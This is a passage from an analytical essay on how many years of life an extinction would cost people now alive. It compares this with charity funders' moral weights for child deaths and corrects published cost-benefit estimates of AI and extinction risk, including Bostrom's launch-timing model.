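| 60 | 21.7 | 10 | 11 |
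| 80 | 8.5 | 0 | 3.9 |
| Average over everyone alive | 44.8 | 36.2 | 28.6 |
| World total (billions) | 372 | 301 | 237 |
| Share of total from people under 20 | 48% | 53% | 54% |
| Share from people aged 65 and over | 3% | 0.2% | 2% |

Only comparisons within a column are meaningful, because the scale is arbitrary. If 50 years counted as 50 instead, every figure in the last column would be about 15 per cent lower, so the drop from 372 to 237 does not make extinction any less bad. Preventing the deaths of 1,000 five-year-olds is worth as much as preventing about 1,600 extinction deaths when counting years left, 1,800 by shortfall from 70, and 1,900 with square-root weights. For 1,000 sixty-year-olds, the figures are about 480, 280 and 380. Compared with counting years left, fair innings therefore makes extinction look slightly less important relative to childhood diseases and considerably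 more important relative to diseases of later life.

### Bostrom's priority for the worse off

The comparison changes when the same technology might either kill people or lengthen their lives. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how soon people now alive should want superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). A failed launch might kill everyone, and a successful one might cure ageing. Waiting would allow more work on safety, but people would keep dying of other causes. He argues that giving priority to the worse off favours an earlier launch.

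He uses "the worse off" to mean people who are old, sick, poor or miserable. They have less to lose if the launch goes wrong and more to gain if it goes right, and many of the old and sick will die if they have to wait for better odds. Giving their interests extra weight makes the best launch date earlier.

Bostrom also considers whether the length of a life should affect who counts as badly off, and distinguishes four ways to judge it:

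- By years remaining, the old are worse off, which favours an earlier launch.
- By years already had, the young are worse off, which favours a later one.
- By total lifespan, the worst off are those whose whole lives would be shortest without superintelligence. In rich countries he thinks these are people of about 80, because the young can expect to benefit from decades of medical progress. This again favours an earlier launch, though he finds the answer unclear for poor countries.
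- On what he calls the "full cup" view, it is bad to die before about 70 but not much better to live far beyond it. This favours a significantly later launch.

He rejects judging patients' claims by the years they have already lived. Suppose a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 of a genetic disease, and one dose of a therapy would let either live to 50. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim. That seems right, but Harris and Williams would agree, because both patients would die at 30 without the therapy. Years already lived matter in the fair innings literature mainly because, as Davies notes, a patient who is about to die will get hardly any more. A catastrophe would put everyone in that position. A 10-year-old killed this year would have lived only 10 years, however long she might have expected to live without superintelligence.

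Bostrom's measure of total lifespan is based on how long people would live without superintelligence, whereas the ex post formula also gives weight to the short lives that a failed launch would produce. Suppose success would let everyone live to 150, and that without a launch a 10-year-old would live to 77 and a 70-year-old to 84. If they wanted only to maximise their expected years, the child should accept a risk of death of up to 52 per cent and the older person up to 82 per cent. With square-root weights, the limits are 38 and 79 per cent. If years after 70 counted for nothing, the child's limit would be only about 6 per cent, allowing for her chance of dying before 70 anyway, and the older person would have nothing to gain or lose. Giving priority to the child's interests is therefore a reason to wait for a safer launch.

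One of Bostrom's supporting claims also looks doubtful. He says people in rich countries have more years left on average than people in poor ones, even allowing for poor countries' younger populations, and that this strengthens the case for speed. But Africans have roughly 47 years left on average at local death rates, while Rousson and Locatelli's averages for twelve European countries range from 35.7 to 45.8. Poverty may still give people a reason to want an earlier launch, but this comparison doesn't suggest that people in poor countries have fewer years left.

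Against the full cup view, Bostrom argues that people undervalue life after 70 because they associate it with illness, loneliness and decline, which a successful superintelligence could remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that late years are worth having, but it is a weaker objection to Harris's argument. Harris accepts that old people may value their remaining years as much as anyone does, and his argument depends only on who has had a fair share.

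Bostrom points out that a fair innings is relative to a normal lifespan, so it would presumably rise if people normally lived to 500. Whether the argument favours delay therefore depends on which norm applies. By the present norm of 70, a 10-year-old is 60 years short and a 75-year-old has had her full share. By a norm of 500, they are 490 and 425 years short, so their claims are almost equal.

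## What global health funders count for one death

Organisations that pay for health programmes in poor countries have to put numbers on these judgements. GiveWell researches charities and recommends those it thinks do the most good for the money. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a large funder, supports many of GiveWell's recommendations. Both publish the values they use. On GiveWell's scale, a young child's death from malaria counts for 116 units and the death of the average person alive for about 94.

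A lot of money depends on these values. Coefficient Giving has committed $4.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026 to 2028, including $2 billion to expand malaria work (Reid 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*).

### GiveWell's weights

GiveWell (2025) measures every benefit in one unit, the value of doubling one person's consumption for a year. Preventing a newborn's death is worth 84 units, a five-year-old's 134 and a forty-year-old's 86. The figure for people over 80 is 12. A funder who accepts these weights should value saving one five-year-old as much as doubling the consumption of 134 people for a year.

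GiveWell measures illness on the same scale, counting 2.3 units for each year of healthy life lost to disability. It gives clubfoot, a deformity, a disability weight of 0.237, so treatment that spared a child 50 years of clubfoot would be worth 0.237 × 50 × 2.3, or about 27 units.

GiveWell's staff used to set the weights by combining their own moral judgements, and some considered the grief a death causes and people's economic contribution at different ages. In early 2019 this gave 48 units for a child's death and 85 for an adult's. GiveWell then paid IDinsight, a research organisation, to ask people living in poverty in Ghana and Kenya for their views. IDinsight's *Measuring people’s preferences as a case study in shifting power* reports that the 1,820 respondents valued saving lives more highly than earlier extrapolations had suggested, and consistently preferred saving children under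 five to saving older people. GiveWell combined their answers with its earlier work and settled on 100 units for either a child or an adult.

GiveWell (2020) explains why it did not simply adopt the survey's results. The questions were hard, and respondents may have given the answers they thought respectable. The results by single year of age were also erratic, with seven- and eight-year-olds valued far above children of six or nine. So GiveWell asked about 70 of its largest donors whom they would rather save, and built a new curve from three sources:

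- 60 per cent from the donors' answers;
- 30 per cent from years of life lost, which also stood in for the Ghana and Kenya survey;
- 10 per cent from the weights of one staff member whose views were near the middle of the staff's.

GiveWell then scaled the curve so that the values of a malaria death under age five and one at five or older averaged 100 units. Those values were 116.9 and 83.1. They later became 116 and 73 because of newer data on the ages at which people die of malaria. GiveWell did not change the curve, so the two values no longer average 100.

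More than half of the age pattern therefore comes from 70 donors, who GiveWell says were not very diverse in race, gender, income or country. GiveWell calls its whole approach unsatisfactory. Its *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes* adds that many people, including some GiveWell staff, would value the outcomes very differently.

### The studies of 2025

GiveWell's *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots (2025)* describes a $299,083 grant to review recent research and try out better survey methods. One problem with the 2019 choice experiments was that 38 per cent of respondents always chose to save children's lives, even when the alternative was cash transfers worth $10 million. Taking those answers literally would greatly inflate the weight on deaths. GiveWell then weighted a young child's death at 116 times a doubling of consumption. It expected the new work to have a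 modest effect, giving a 5 per cent chance that the literature review would shift that ratio by more than half and a 15 per cent chance that a full follow-up survey would, if it funded one.

IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* reports the results of pilots in Kenya and India. The Kenyan answers were broadly similar to those of 2019. About a quarter of the respondents there said that no number of cash recipients would persuade them to give up saving one more child. The researchers gave people time to think, checked that they had understood, and rewarded honest answers, but none of this made the answers more consistent. They recommended keeping the 2019 method for weighing lives against consumption.

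These studies do not seem to have changed the weights so far. IDinsight understands that GiveWell is preparing to collect more data, but GiveWell's *How We’re Searching for the Best Ways to Help in 2026* (2026) does not include revising the weights in the year's plans. A new exchange rate between lives and consumption would change the value of every death in the same proportion, so it would not affect how a child's death compares with the average death in an extinction, which depends only on the age curve.

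### The average victim on GiveWell's scale

Multiplying GiveWell's weight at each age by the number of people of that age in 2026 gives the following table.

| Age | Weight per death | Total units (billions) | Units per year left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | about 100 | 13.0 | 1.3 |
| 1–4 | 127 | 65.1 | 1.7 |
| 5–9 | 134 | 89.5 | 1.9 |
| 10–14 | 133 | 91.7 | 2.1 |
| 15–19 | 126 | 84.0 | 2.1 |
| 20–24 | 118 | 74.2 | 2.1 |
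| 25–29 | 113 | 68.4 | 2.2 |
| 30–34 | 106 | 63.1 | 2.3 |
| 35–39 | 100 | 60.5 | 2.4 |
| 40–44 | 86 | 47.6 | 2.4 |
| 45–49 | 76 | 37.3 | 2.4 |
| 50–54 | 65 | 30.1 | 2.3 |
| 55–59 | 55 | 23.8 | 2.3 |
| 60–64 | 40 | 15.2 | 2.0 |
| 65–69 | 31 | 9.2 | 1.9 |
| 70–74 | 21 | 5.1 | 1.6 |
| 75–79 | 17 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 80 and over | 12 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Everyone | 94 | 783 | 2.1 |

(The infant weight is an average of 84 in the first week of life, 85 in the rest of the first month and 101 after that. The last column uses the 2026 world life table.)

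The deaths of everyone alive would total 783 billion units on GiveWell's scale, or 94.3 per person. That is as bad as everyone forgoing a doubling of their consumption for 94 years. People under 20 account for 44 per cent of the total, compared with 48 per cent when every year of life lost counts the same, because the weights for infants are low relative to the years they have left.

How a child's death compares with this average depends on the child's age. In one model of malnutrition treatment, where a third of the children are under one and the rest are aged one to four, GiveWell values preventing a death at 118 units, or 1.25 times the average for everyone alive. About 70 per cent of the people who die of malaria are under five, so the average malaria death counts for roughly 104 units, a tenth more than the average death in an extinction.

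Earlier weights gave different answers. Under the staff weights of early 2019, counting everyone aged five or over as an adult, the average person alive counted for 82 units and a young child for 48, less than three-fifths as much. Later that year the two were equal. The ratio of a young child's weight to the average person's doubled in about two years, although children's life expectancy had hardly changed.

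Applying these weights to an event that leaves no survivors is also a problem. A year of remaining life counts most for people aged 35 to 49, as the last column of the table shows. GiveWell noticed a similar bump in the donors' answers and thought it made sense, because people of roughly these ages are the most likely to have dependants. But, as with Murray's defence of the earlier age weights, this reason does not apply when the dependants die too. If each remaining year counted no more for people aged 20 to 59 than for teenagers, the average would fall from 94 units to about 90.

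The weight funders give a death may also partly reflect grief. GiveWell reports that a moderate number of respondents to the 2019 survey mentioned the emotional burden of losing a child when explaining why they preferred to save lives. Nobody would be left to grieve after an extinction, so any part of a weight that reflects bereavement should be subtracted before applying the weight to the whole world. GiveWell does not model grief separately, so the size of that part is unknown, though it could well be larger for children than for old people.

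### Coefficient Giving's price for a healthy year

Coefficient Giving starts with the value of a year of life instead of the value of a death. Its *Cost-Effectiveness* measures benefits in a unit written $CG. One $CG is the benefit of giving $1 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. The funder assumes that a 1 per cent rise in income does everyone the same good, so a dollar given to someone on $500 a year is worth $CG 100.

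A year of healthy life, or one DALY averted, counts for about $CG 100,000. That is the same as raising 200 people's incomes by 1 per cent, since each rise counts for $500, or 1 per cent of the $50,000 reference income. Most studies find that people would give up between six months' and ten years' income for an extra healthy year, or $25,000 to $500,000 at the reference income, so the chosen figure is in the lower part of the range.

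In 2021, Open Philanthropy doubled the value it placed on a year of life from $50,000 to $100,000, citing several kinds of evidence. People in rich countries act as if a year of life expectancy were worth 2.5 to 4 years of income. Estimates from poorer countries range from about 0.6 years of income in rural Bangladesh to about 7 in China. Surveys of life satisfaction suggest that someone near the global poverty line would need about 64 times the income to be twice as satisfied. Open Philanthropy settled on a value equivalent to two years' income, partly to stay close to GiveWell's.

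The two scales can be compared by converting both to natural logarithms, which economists use to measure income gains in this model. A doubling of income is worth ln 2, or 0.69, so GiveWell's 2.3 doublings per healthy year are worth 2.3 × 0.69 = 1.6 log units. Coefficient Giving's figure is 200 × 0.01 = 2 log units, or 25 per cent more. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) confirms that the funder weighs health against income 25 per cent more heavily than GiveWell does.

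### How many healthy years to count for a death

To value a death, Coefficient Giving also needs a number of years. Its published conversion dates from 2021, when Open Philanthropy compared three figures for a child under five who dies of malaria:

| Basis | DALYs per death | Value at $CG 100,000 per DALY |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell's weights | 51 | $CG 5.1 million |
| Kenya's life table | 68 | $CG 6.8 million |
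| Global Burden of Disease reference table | over 84 | over $CG 8.4 million |

Open Philanthropy chose 51 DALYs for a child's death from malaria by dividing GiveWell's weight for that death by the 2.3 units for a healthy year. The same method gives 32 DALYs for an adult malaria death. It saw a moral case for using one reference life table for everyone, but it wanted to estimate the difference its money made. It thought even 68 years seemed optimistic, because the children an extra grant saves are probably poorer and sicker than the average Kenyan child. But Open Philanthropy was mostly deferring to GiveWell, and it expected to revisit the question.

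The 51 is a moral weight expressed in years, not a prediction that the child would have lived to about 53. It already includes the view that a very young child's death is less bad than the number of years lost would suggest.

The same conversion gives 94.3 / 2.3 = 41 DALYs, or $CG 4.1 million, for the average person alive, and about 340 billion DALYs for the whole world. The world total is close to the 372 billion years on the world life table, but this is partly luck, since GiveWell's weights could have had quite a different shape.

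The value of a healthy year is different from the price a funder will pay for one. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving lowered the minimum return on its global health grants from about 2,000 times their cost to about 1,000 times. Coefficient Giving will now pay up to $100 for a healthy year, up from $50. At 51 DALYs, this is $5,100 to prevent a young child's death from malaria, leaving aside any other benefits. The figure for someone of average age and weight is $4,100.

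When Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy, it applied this framework only to global health and wellbeing. It divided its money between that work and causes such as the far future without measuring them all on one scale, so it would not necessarily pay $4,100 to prevent one expected death from extinction.

### Years discounted at 3 per cent

Charity Entrepreneurship, now called AIM, evaluates ideas for new charities and helps people start them. To compare deaths with disability, it has discounted years of life at 3 per cent a year, as the original DALY did. Critics object that it has since begun to discount health effects at 1.5 per cent. Using the lower rate for deaths would raise the value it gives a death by about 42 per cent.

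The arithmetic supports the critics. Someone who dies with 60 years left loses 27.8 discounted years at 3 per cent and 39.6 at 1.5 per cent, which is 42 per cent more. If an evaluator uses the higher rate for deaths and the lower one for disability, it will undervalue a charity that saves lives by about 30 per cent relative to one that treats a chronic illness.

The discount rate isn't the only doubtful part of the figure. The Happier Lives Institute's work on the badness of death could justify cutting the value assigned to a death by half or more, so correcting the rate alone might move the figure further from the right answer. This is a good reason to review all the assumptions together, but it doesn't justify using two discount rates in the same comparison in the meantime.

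A higher discount rate also narrows the gap between the years lost in a young child's death and in the average death. Without a discount, a child under five loses 1.6 times as many years as the average person. At 1.5 per cent, the child loses 44.6 discounted years and the average person 31.2, a ratio of 1.4. At 3 per cent, the figures are 29.7 and 23.1, a ratio of 1.3.

### Children, old people and the average death

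The ratio of 1.6 comes from the world life table, where a child under five has 73.6 years left and the average person has 44.8. But malaria programmes mostly save children in Africa, where death rates are higher. A newborn in Nigeria can expect to live 55.0 years. Using each country's own life table, the average person in the world has 43.6 years left, so the ratio for the Nigerian newborn is 1.26. Dividing Open Philanthropy's figure of 68 years for a young child in Kenya by the same average gives a ratio of about 1.6.

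The ratio falls for Nigeria because local death rates lower the newborn's life expectancy by almost 19 years but the world average by only about one year. Local tables raise the concern about equality discussed earlier, but they are the right choice for predicting how many years a programme will add.

The ratio reverses for diseases of old age. WHO's figures for ischaemic heart disease imply about 22 DALYs per death, including a small amount for illness before death. On the same reference table, an extinction would take at least 57.7 years from the average person, or 2.6 times as much. GiveWell might soon have to value such deaths, because it is considering work on hypertension, which causes heart disease and strokes.

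The next table shows both comparisons on three scales.

| Scale | Child under five | Average person | Aged 70–74 | Child ÷ average | Average ÷ aged 70–74 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years, world table | 73.6 | 44.8 | 12.9 | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| Years discounted at 3% | 29.7 | 23.1 | 10.7 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| GiveWell's units | 118 | 94 | 21 | 1.3 | 4.5 |

GiveWell's weights give a smaller gap between the child and the average person than plain years do, and a larger gap between the average person and someone in their early seventies. A funder who switched from plain years to these weights would therefore consider extinction more important relative to both malaria and heart disease.

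### Using one scale for both sides

The years of life lost in an extinction can be compared with a funder's value per death only if both figures use the same life table, discount rate and age weights.

Suppose a donor can pay for either of two projects at the same cost. One would prevent the deaths of 1,000 children under five. The other would reduce the probability of extinction by about one in seven million, preventing about 1,200 expected deaths among the 8.3 billion people now alive. For the first project, the donor multiplies 1,000 by 29.7 years, the figure for a young child's death in a table of discounted DALYs, and gets 29,700. For the second, she multiplies 1,200 by 44.8 undiscounted years and gets about 53,800. The second project seems to do 1.8 times as much good.

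| Scale | 1,000 children | 1,200 extinction deaths | Better project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years, world table | 73,600 | 53,800 | Saving the children |
| Years discounted at 3% | 29,700 | 27,700 | Saving the children |
| WHO reference table | about 89,500 | about 69,200 | Saving the children |
| GiveWell's units | 118,000 | 113,000 | Saving the children |
| Discounted for children, undiscounted for extinction | 29,700 | 53,800 | Reducing extinction risk |

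Saving the children is better on all four consistent scales, though only slightly on two. The donor reached the opposite conclusion because the discount removed three-fifths of the children's years but none of the years lost in an extinction.

Mixing life tables produces the opposite bias. If the child's 89.5 years come from the WHO reference table and the average person's 44.8 from the world table, the child's death looks twice as bad as the average death instead of about 1.6 times as bad. The same mixture makes an extinction death look about 2.0 times as bad as a death from heart disease instead of 2.6 times.

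The mistake is hardest to spot when both figures look like ordinary years. Open Philanthropy's 51 DALYs for a child include GiveWell's age weights, but the 44.8 years on the world table do not. Dividing the first by the second gives a plausible but wrong ratio of 1.14. With the same age weights, the figure for the average person is 41, and the correct ratio is 1.24.

The cost of saving a life can mislead in a similar way. In 2021, Open Philanthropy estimated that grants at the margin of GiveWell's funding did as much good as preventing one death under five for every $4,000 to $4,500 spent. Actually preventing such a death cost $6,000 to $7,000. The first figure is lower because it also counts the programmes' other benefits, such as higher incomes later. Anyone who compares it with the cost of preventing an extinction death should also count the other benefits of preventing extinction.

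If a source doesn't explain its figure, the size of the figure often indicates the method. For the death of a child under five, a figure in the low thirties or just below probably includes the 3 per cent discount, and one near 50 may come from GiveWell's weights. A national or world life table usually gives a figure between 55 and the low eighties, and a figure above about 84 suggests a reference table.

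## Estimates of AI and extinction risk that count only people now alive

Several writers have estimated how bad extinction would be for people already alive, or how much it would be worth paying to prevent it. Those who count years assume each death loses between 25 and 45 years of life. Others assign each death a monetary value, usually the same at every age. Using the full average of 44.8 years instead changes most of their results by less than half. The main exception is Bostrom's calculation of how long to delay superintelligence, where realistic death rates can lengthen the delay from months to years.

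### Lewis's price for a year of life

Lewis was writing in 2018 about extinction from any cause, not only AI. His calculation goes as follows:

1. Extinction would cost 7.6 billion people 32.5 years each, or 247 billion years in total.
2. The risk is 1 per cent over the century, spread evenly, which is about 0.01 per cent in any one year.
3. Spending $1 billion in a year would cut that year's risk by a hundredth. He borrows this assumption from Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who wrote about biological threats.
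4. That is a reduction of about one in a million. Lewis makes it 1.3 in a million, which saves about 330,000 expected years of life.

He puts the cost at between $1,500 and $26,000 per year of life, with a mean of $9,200.

Lewis subtracts a mean age of 38 from a life expectancy of 70.5, which gives an average of 32.5 years left. The mean age is too high. Carey and Rao put it at 32.7 in 2020, and on UN figures it is still only 34.3 in 2026. The life expectancy is a little too low, since Carey and Rao give 72.0 for 2020. They estimate that people had an average of 44.2 years left that year, 11.7 more than Lewis's figure. The mean age accounts for 5.3 years of the difference and the life expectancy for 1.5. The other 4.9 come from using subtraction to estimate the average years left.

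Counting 44.8 years of life lost per death cuts the mean cost per year of life saved by 27 per cent, from $9,200 to about $6,700, and the range becomes $1,100 to $19,000. Using the larger 2026 population as well lowers the mean to about $6,100. Lewis's conclusion that the best global health programmes are better value still holds, since Coefficient Giving pays at most $100 for a year of healthy life.

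A bigger problem with the mean is that dividing $1 billion by 330,000 years gives about $3,000 per year, not $9,200. The figures differ because Lewis enters his inputs as ranges and averages the cost per year over all the combinations, so the cases where the money achieves little pull the average up. Suppose a $1 billion project is equally likely to save 100,000 or 500,000 years. The cost is $10,000 per year in one case and $2,000 in the other, an average of $6,000. But the project saves 300,000 years on average, which works out to about $3,300 per year. Someone who wants to save as many expected years as possible should divide the cost by the average number of years saved, which gives about $2,000 per year for Lewis's model with 372 billion years at stake.

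Lewis also reports that changing the shape of his distributions can move his mean by a factor of about two. Either of these choices matters more than the age correction, and so does the level of risk. He describes his figures as cautious by the standards of people who work on extinction risk, and a risk ten times as high would cut the cost of saving each year of life to a tenth.

### Bostrom's 40 years against 1,400

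Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, people have 40 years left on average, a figure he gets by subtracting a median age of a little over 30 from a life expectancy of about 73 and rounding. He assumes that if the launch succeeds, medicine would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. A person who always faced that rate would live for another 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400.

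If the launch has a probability p of killing everyone, it raises average life expectancy when

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

so p has to be below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97.1 per cent. With 44.8 years instead of 40, the limit is 96.8 per cent. An extra year of ordinary life lowers it by only 1/1,400, or 0.07 percentage points, so no plausible correction for age could matter much. Even for a newborn with 73.8 years left, the limit would be 94.7 per cent.

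The correction matters more in a variant where success adds only 20 years of life, perhaps because ageing itself proves incurable. The answer then depends on whether one holds fixed the 20-year gain or Bostrom's resulting total of 60 years.

| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Highest acceptable risk with 40 years left | With 44.8 years left |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 96.8% |
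| 20 years more than without it | 33.3% | 30.9% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 25.3% |

These limits fall when people have more to lose, and they hide large differences between ages. If everyone stood to gain 20 years, a five-year-old with 71 years left should accept a risk of up to 22 per cent, and an 80-year-old with 8.5 years left up to 70 per cent.

Bostrom also allows for life getting better. If a year after a successful launch were worth twice as much as a year now, the limit in the 20-year variant would rise from 33.3 to 66.7 per cent. The age correction would then lower the limit by only about one percentage point, if the gain stayed at 20 years.

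### How long to wait

In Bostrom's next model, people can postpone the launch while safety research lowers the risk. The figure of 40 years causes a larger error here, because he turns it into a constant death rate of 1/40, or 2.5 per cent a year. The real rate is much lower. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, about 0.75 per cent of the world's population. People can have an average of 40 or 45 years left at such a low death rate because most of them are young and won't die for decades.

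Suppose launching an advanced AI today would have a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone, and each year of research removes a tenth of the remaining risk. Waiting a year would then save about 2 per cent of people, on average, from dying in a failed launch. In Bostrom's model, 2.5 per cent of people would die during that year, but a fifth of them would have died in a failed launch anyway, so about 2 per cent would die because of the delay. The two effects almost balance, and the best wait is only eight months. At the real death rate, only 0.6 per cent would die because of the first year's delay, so waiting is clearly worth it.

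The general rule in this model is to launch once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k),

where m₀ is the death rate before launch, m₁ is the rate after success, and k is the rate at which research reduces the risk. (For a tenth a year, k is 0.105.) With Bostrom's 2.5 per cent, the target is a risk of 18.6 per cent, and a risk of 20 per cent falls that far in eight months. Replacing 40 years with 44.8, but keeping the death rate constant, lengthens the wait to 19 months.

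Using realistic death rates has a much larger effect. The rate for people now alive starts at about 0.75 per cent and climbs to around 1.25 per cent after twenty years as they age. This increases the best wait from eight months to about nine years. If the initial risk is 50 per cent, the best wait rises from 9.4 years to about 16. If it is 5 per cent, launching at once is still best.

This seems to me a serious flaw in the waiting times, and Bostrom's more elaborate models start from the same constant rate. It also shows why an average number of years left isn't always enough, since two populations with the same average can lose very different numbers of people over the next decade, depending on their age structure.

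### An objection to Bostrom's model

Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom leaves out most of what people want. They care about future generations, for instance, as well as their own lifespans. Haggstrom doubts that an ordinary person would accept even a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He also thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

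He cites no survey, but his guess is plausible. Someone who would accept a risk of at most 1 per cent values 1,400 years of life only about 1 per cent more than 40. Either they place almost no value on the extra centuries or they care about something besides their own lifespan.

Bostrom allows for extra years being worth less to people who already have many, and notes that few would toss a coin between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. But the rate of diminishing value he takes from health economics would lower the 97 per cent limit only to about 93 per cent. On wider concerns, he says that he is examining one moral perspective, the person-affecting one, and that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. The 97 per cent limit is therefore only the point at which a launch stops raising average life expectancy, and does not show that anyone ought to accept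 that risk.

### From cost per life to cost per year

Some estimates stop at a cost per life. An informal one from effective altruists, who try to find the most effective ways of doing good, starts with the assumption that $250 billion would remove a hundredth of the risk from biological catastrophes. If that risk is 3 per cent this century, the spending would save

8 billion × 0.03 × 0.01 = 2.4 million expected lives,

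at about $104,000 each. Treating this as too cautious, the estimate settles on $1,000 as a rough best guess. For AI, it assumes that $100 million a year for thirty years would remove a hundredth of a 10 per cent risk. That saves 8 million expected lives for $3 billion, or $375 each.

None of these figures accounts for age. Dividing them by 44.8 gives the cost per year of life if the catastrophe would otherwise happen soon. But the estimates cover a century, and spreading the risk evenly over that period multiplies the cost per year of life by about 3.5, the factor found earlier.

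| Spending on | Cost per life | Cost per year of life, catastrophe soon | Cost per year of life, risk spread over a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological risk, cautious | $104,000 | $2,300 | about $8,000 |
| Biological risk, best guess | $1,000 | $22 | about $80 |
| AI risk | $375 | $8 | about $30 |
| Children's lives, at $4,500 each | $4,500 | $61 | – |

Measured by lives saved, the AI spending looks 12 times as good as saving a child for $4,500. Measured by years of life saved, it looks about seven times as good, because a child under five has 73.6 years left. If the risk is spread over a century, the spending looks only about twice as good.

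The assumption about AI spending is far less certain than any of these corrections. Additional money may well achieve much less than the first few billion dollars, which could easily eliminate a two-to-one advantage.

Another informal model did count years. It assumed a population of 9.8 billion in 2050 and a loss of 25 quality-adjusted years (years of life marked down for poor health) per person. That makes 245 billion, almost the same total as Lewis's. People alive in the late 2040s would have about 42 years left on average before any deduction for health, so 25 looks too low.

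The model's cost estimate was £2 per year of life, assuming that 10,000 researchers working for ten years could lower the risk by one percentage point. Using 42 years would reduce the cost to about £1.20. One of the model's builders later thought the estimate should have been at least ten or a hundred times higher.

### Shulman and Thornley's price per death

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, ask whether the United States should pay for a ten-year programme against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion, of which AI safety and governance might take up to $10 billion. A global catastrophe, in their sense, kills at least 5 billion people. Their most cautious calculation has four steps:

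1. The programme lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points.
2. Everyone is equally likely to be among the victims, so each American's chance of dying falls by at least five-ninths of that.
3. Over 330 million people, this saves 181,500 American lives on average.
4. At $7 million per life, the benefit is $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7 per cent a year for ten years.

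They think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more likely. With that figure, along with the Department of Transportation's main value of $11.8 million per life and a 3 per cent discount rate, the benefits are over twenty times the costs.

Age plays no part in those four steps. A five-year-old and an 80-year-old each count for $7 million, which raises the problem Sunstein saw in any fixed price per death. But Shulman and Thornley also try counting years. From a projected US population and life-expectancy statistics, they calculate that a catastrophe killing every American in 2033 would take 14.58 billion years of life. That is about 44.2 years each on the population of 330 million in their main calculation, so they have already used the full average and there is nothing to correct. (Everyone's risk is equal, so this average applies even though some people survive.)

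At $100,000 per healthy year, the average American's death counts for $4.4 million and the programme's benefit drops from $646 billion to $412 billion, which only just covers its cost. At $50,000 per year, an older benchmark in American medicine, the benefit would be $206 billion, less than the cost. With the reduction of 0.5 percentage points that they think more likely, the benefit would be about $1 trillion, well above the cost. So counting years instead of deaths matters only if the programme does no better than their cautious assumption.

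They count years again to exclude Americans not yet born. About 80 per cent of the years saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would go to Americans who were alive in 2025, so they take 80 per cent of $646 billion, which is $517 billion. This mixes two measures, because the $646 billion is based on deaths and the 80 per cent on years. Children born after 2025 would account for a fifth of the years but perhaps only a tenth of the deaths, so the method slightly understates the benefit to people already alive, though the programme passes either way.

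### Jones's 40-year-old

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies a similar price to AI risk alone. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's annual output per person of about $85,000.

He then builds a model in which a single typical person decides how much to spend over the next ten years to reduce a 1 per cent risk of extinction at the end of that time. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending one full year's gross domestic product (GDP) would remove a quarter of it. The best choice is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with varied inputs. The best choice averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, but in a third of the simulations it was to spend nothing.

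Jones accounts for age only through a typical person, who is 40 and has 40 years left to live. Valuing that person's life at $10 million makes each remaining year worth $250,000. The risk comes ten years later, when the person has 30 years left, so Jones lowers the value of life to $7.5 million.

Real Americans would lose more, because they had an average of 45.8 years left to live by Goldstein and Lee's calculation. Over a decade, that average would fall by slightly less than ten years, to about 36. At $250,000 a year, the remaining years are worth $9 million per person, and optimal spending rises to about 17.8 per cent of GDP. If $10 million is instead the value of an average American life with 45.8 years left, each year is worth less. The remaining years after a decade are then worth $7.9 million per person, and optimal spending is 16.4 per cent of GDP.

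Either change affects the result less than Jones's other assumptions do. Halving the risk to 0.5 per cent cuts optimal spending to 8.3 per cent of GDP. If spending could remove only a fifth of the risk instead of half, optimal spending would be 5.9 per cent. With everything else unchanged, the optimal amount would be zero if the risk were below about 0.24 per cent.

Age matters more to the comparison Jones begins with. He notes that the United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. A 1 per cent risk of extinction is about three times as high. But Americans who died of COVID-19 had only about a quarter as many years left as the average American, so the AI risk is about 13 times as large in expected years of life lost. Jones doesn't claim that the pandemic response was the right size, so this doesn't prove that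 spending should be 13 times as high. But counting deaths rather than years of life makes his analogy look weaker than it is.

### Estimates with no human lifespan in them

Two other models deal with AI risk but fit the question less closely. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Growiec and Prettner ask how much consumption a benevolent planner would give up every year, forever, to remove the risk from transformative AI. The planner would give up at least 10 per cent, even if the risk is at the bottom of the range that AI experts give.

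The planner has no lifespan, so there is no figure for years lost per death to replace. The planner's horizon is also infinite, so the result isn't limited to people now alive, though the 3 per cent discount rate in the main version keeps the far future from dominating.

The research group Rethink Priorities (2023) built a software tool that compares projects in global health, animal welfare and the reduction of existential risk. It can project effects a thousand years ahead, so its results for extinction are not near-termist estimates either. The group found that much of a project's expected value came from unlikely combinations of extreme inputs. With the placeholder settings, a very large AI safety project had a 97.3 per cent chance of having no effect. In such a model, changing the years lost per death from 40 to 45 would be hard to notice among the other uncertainties.

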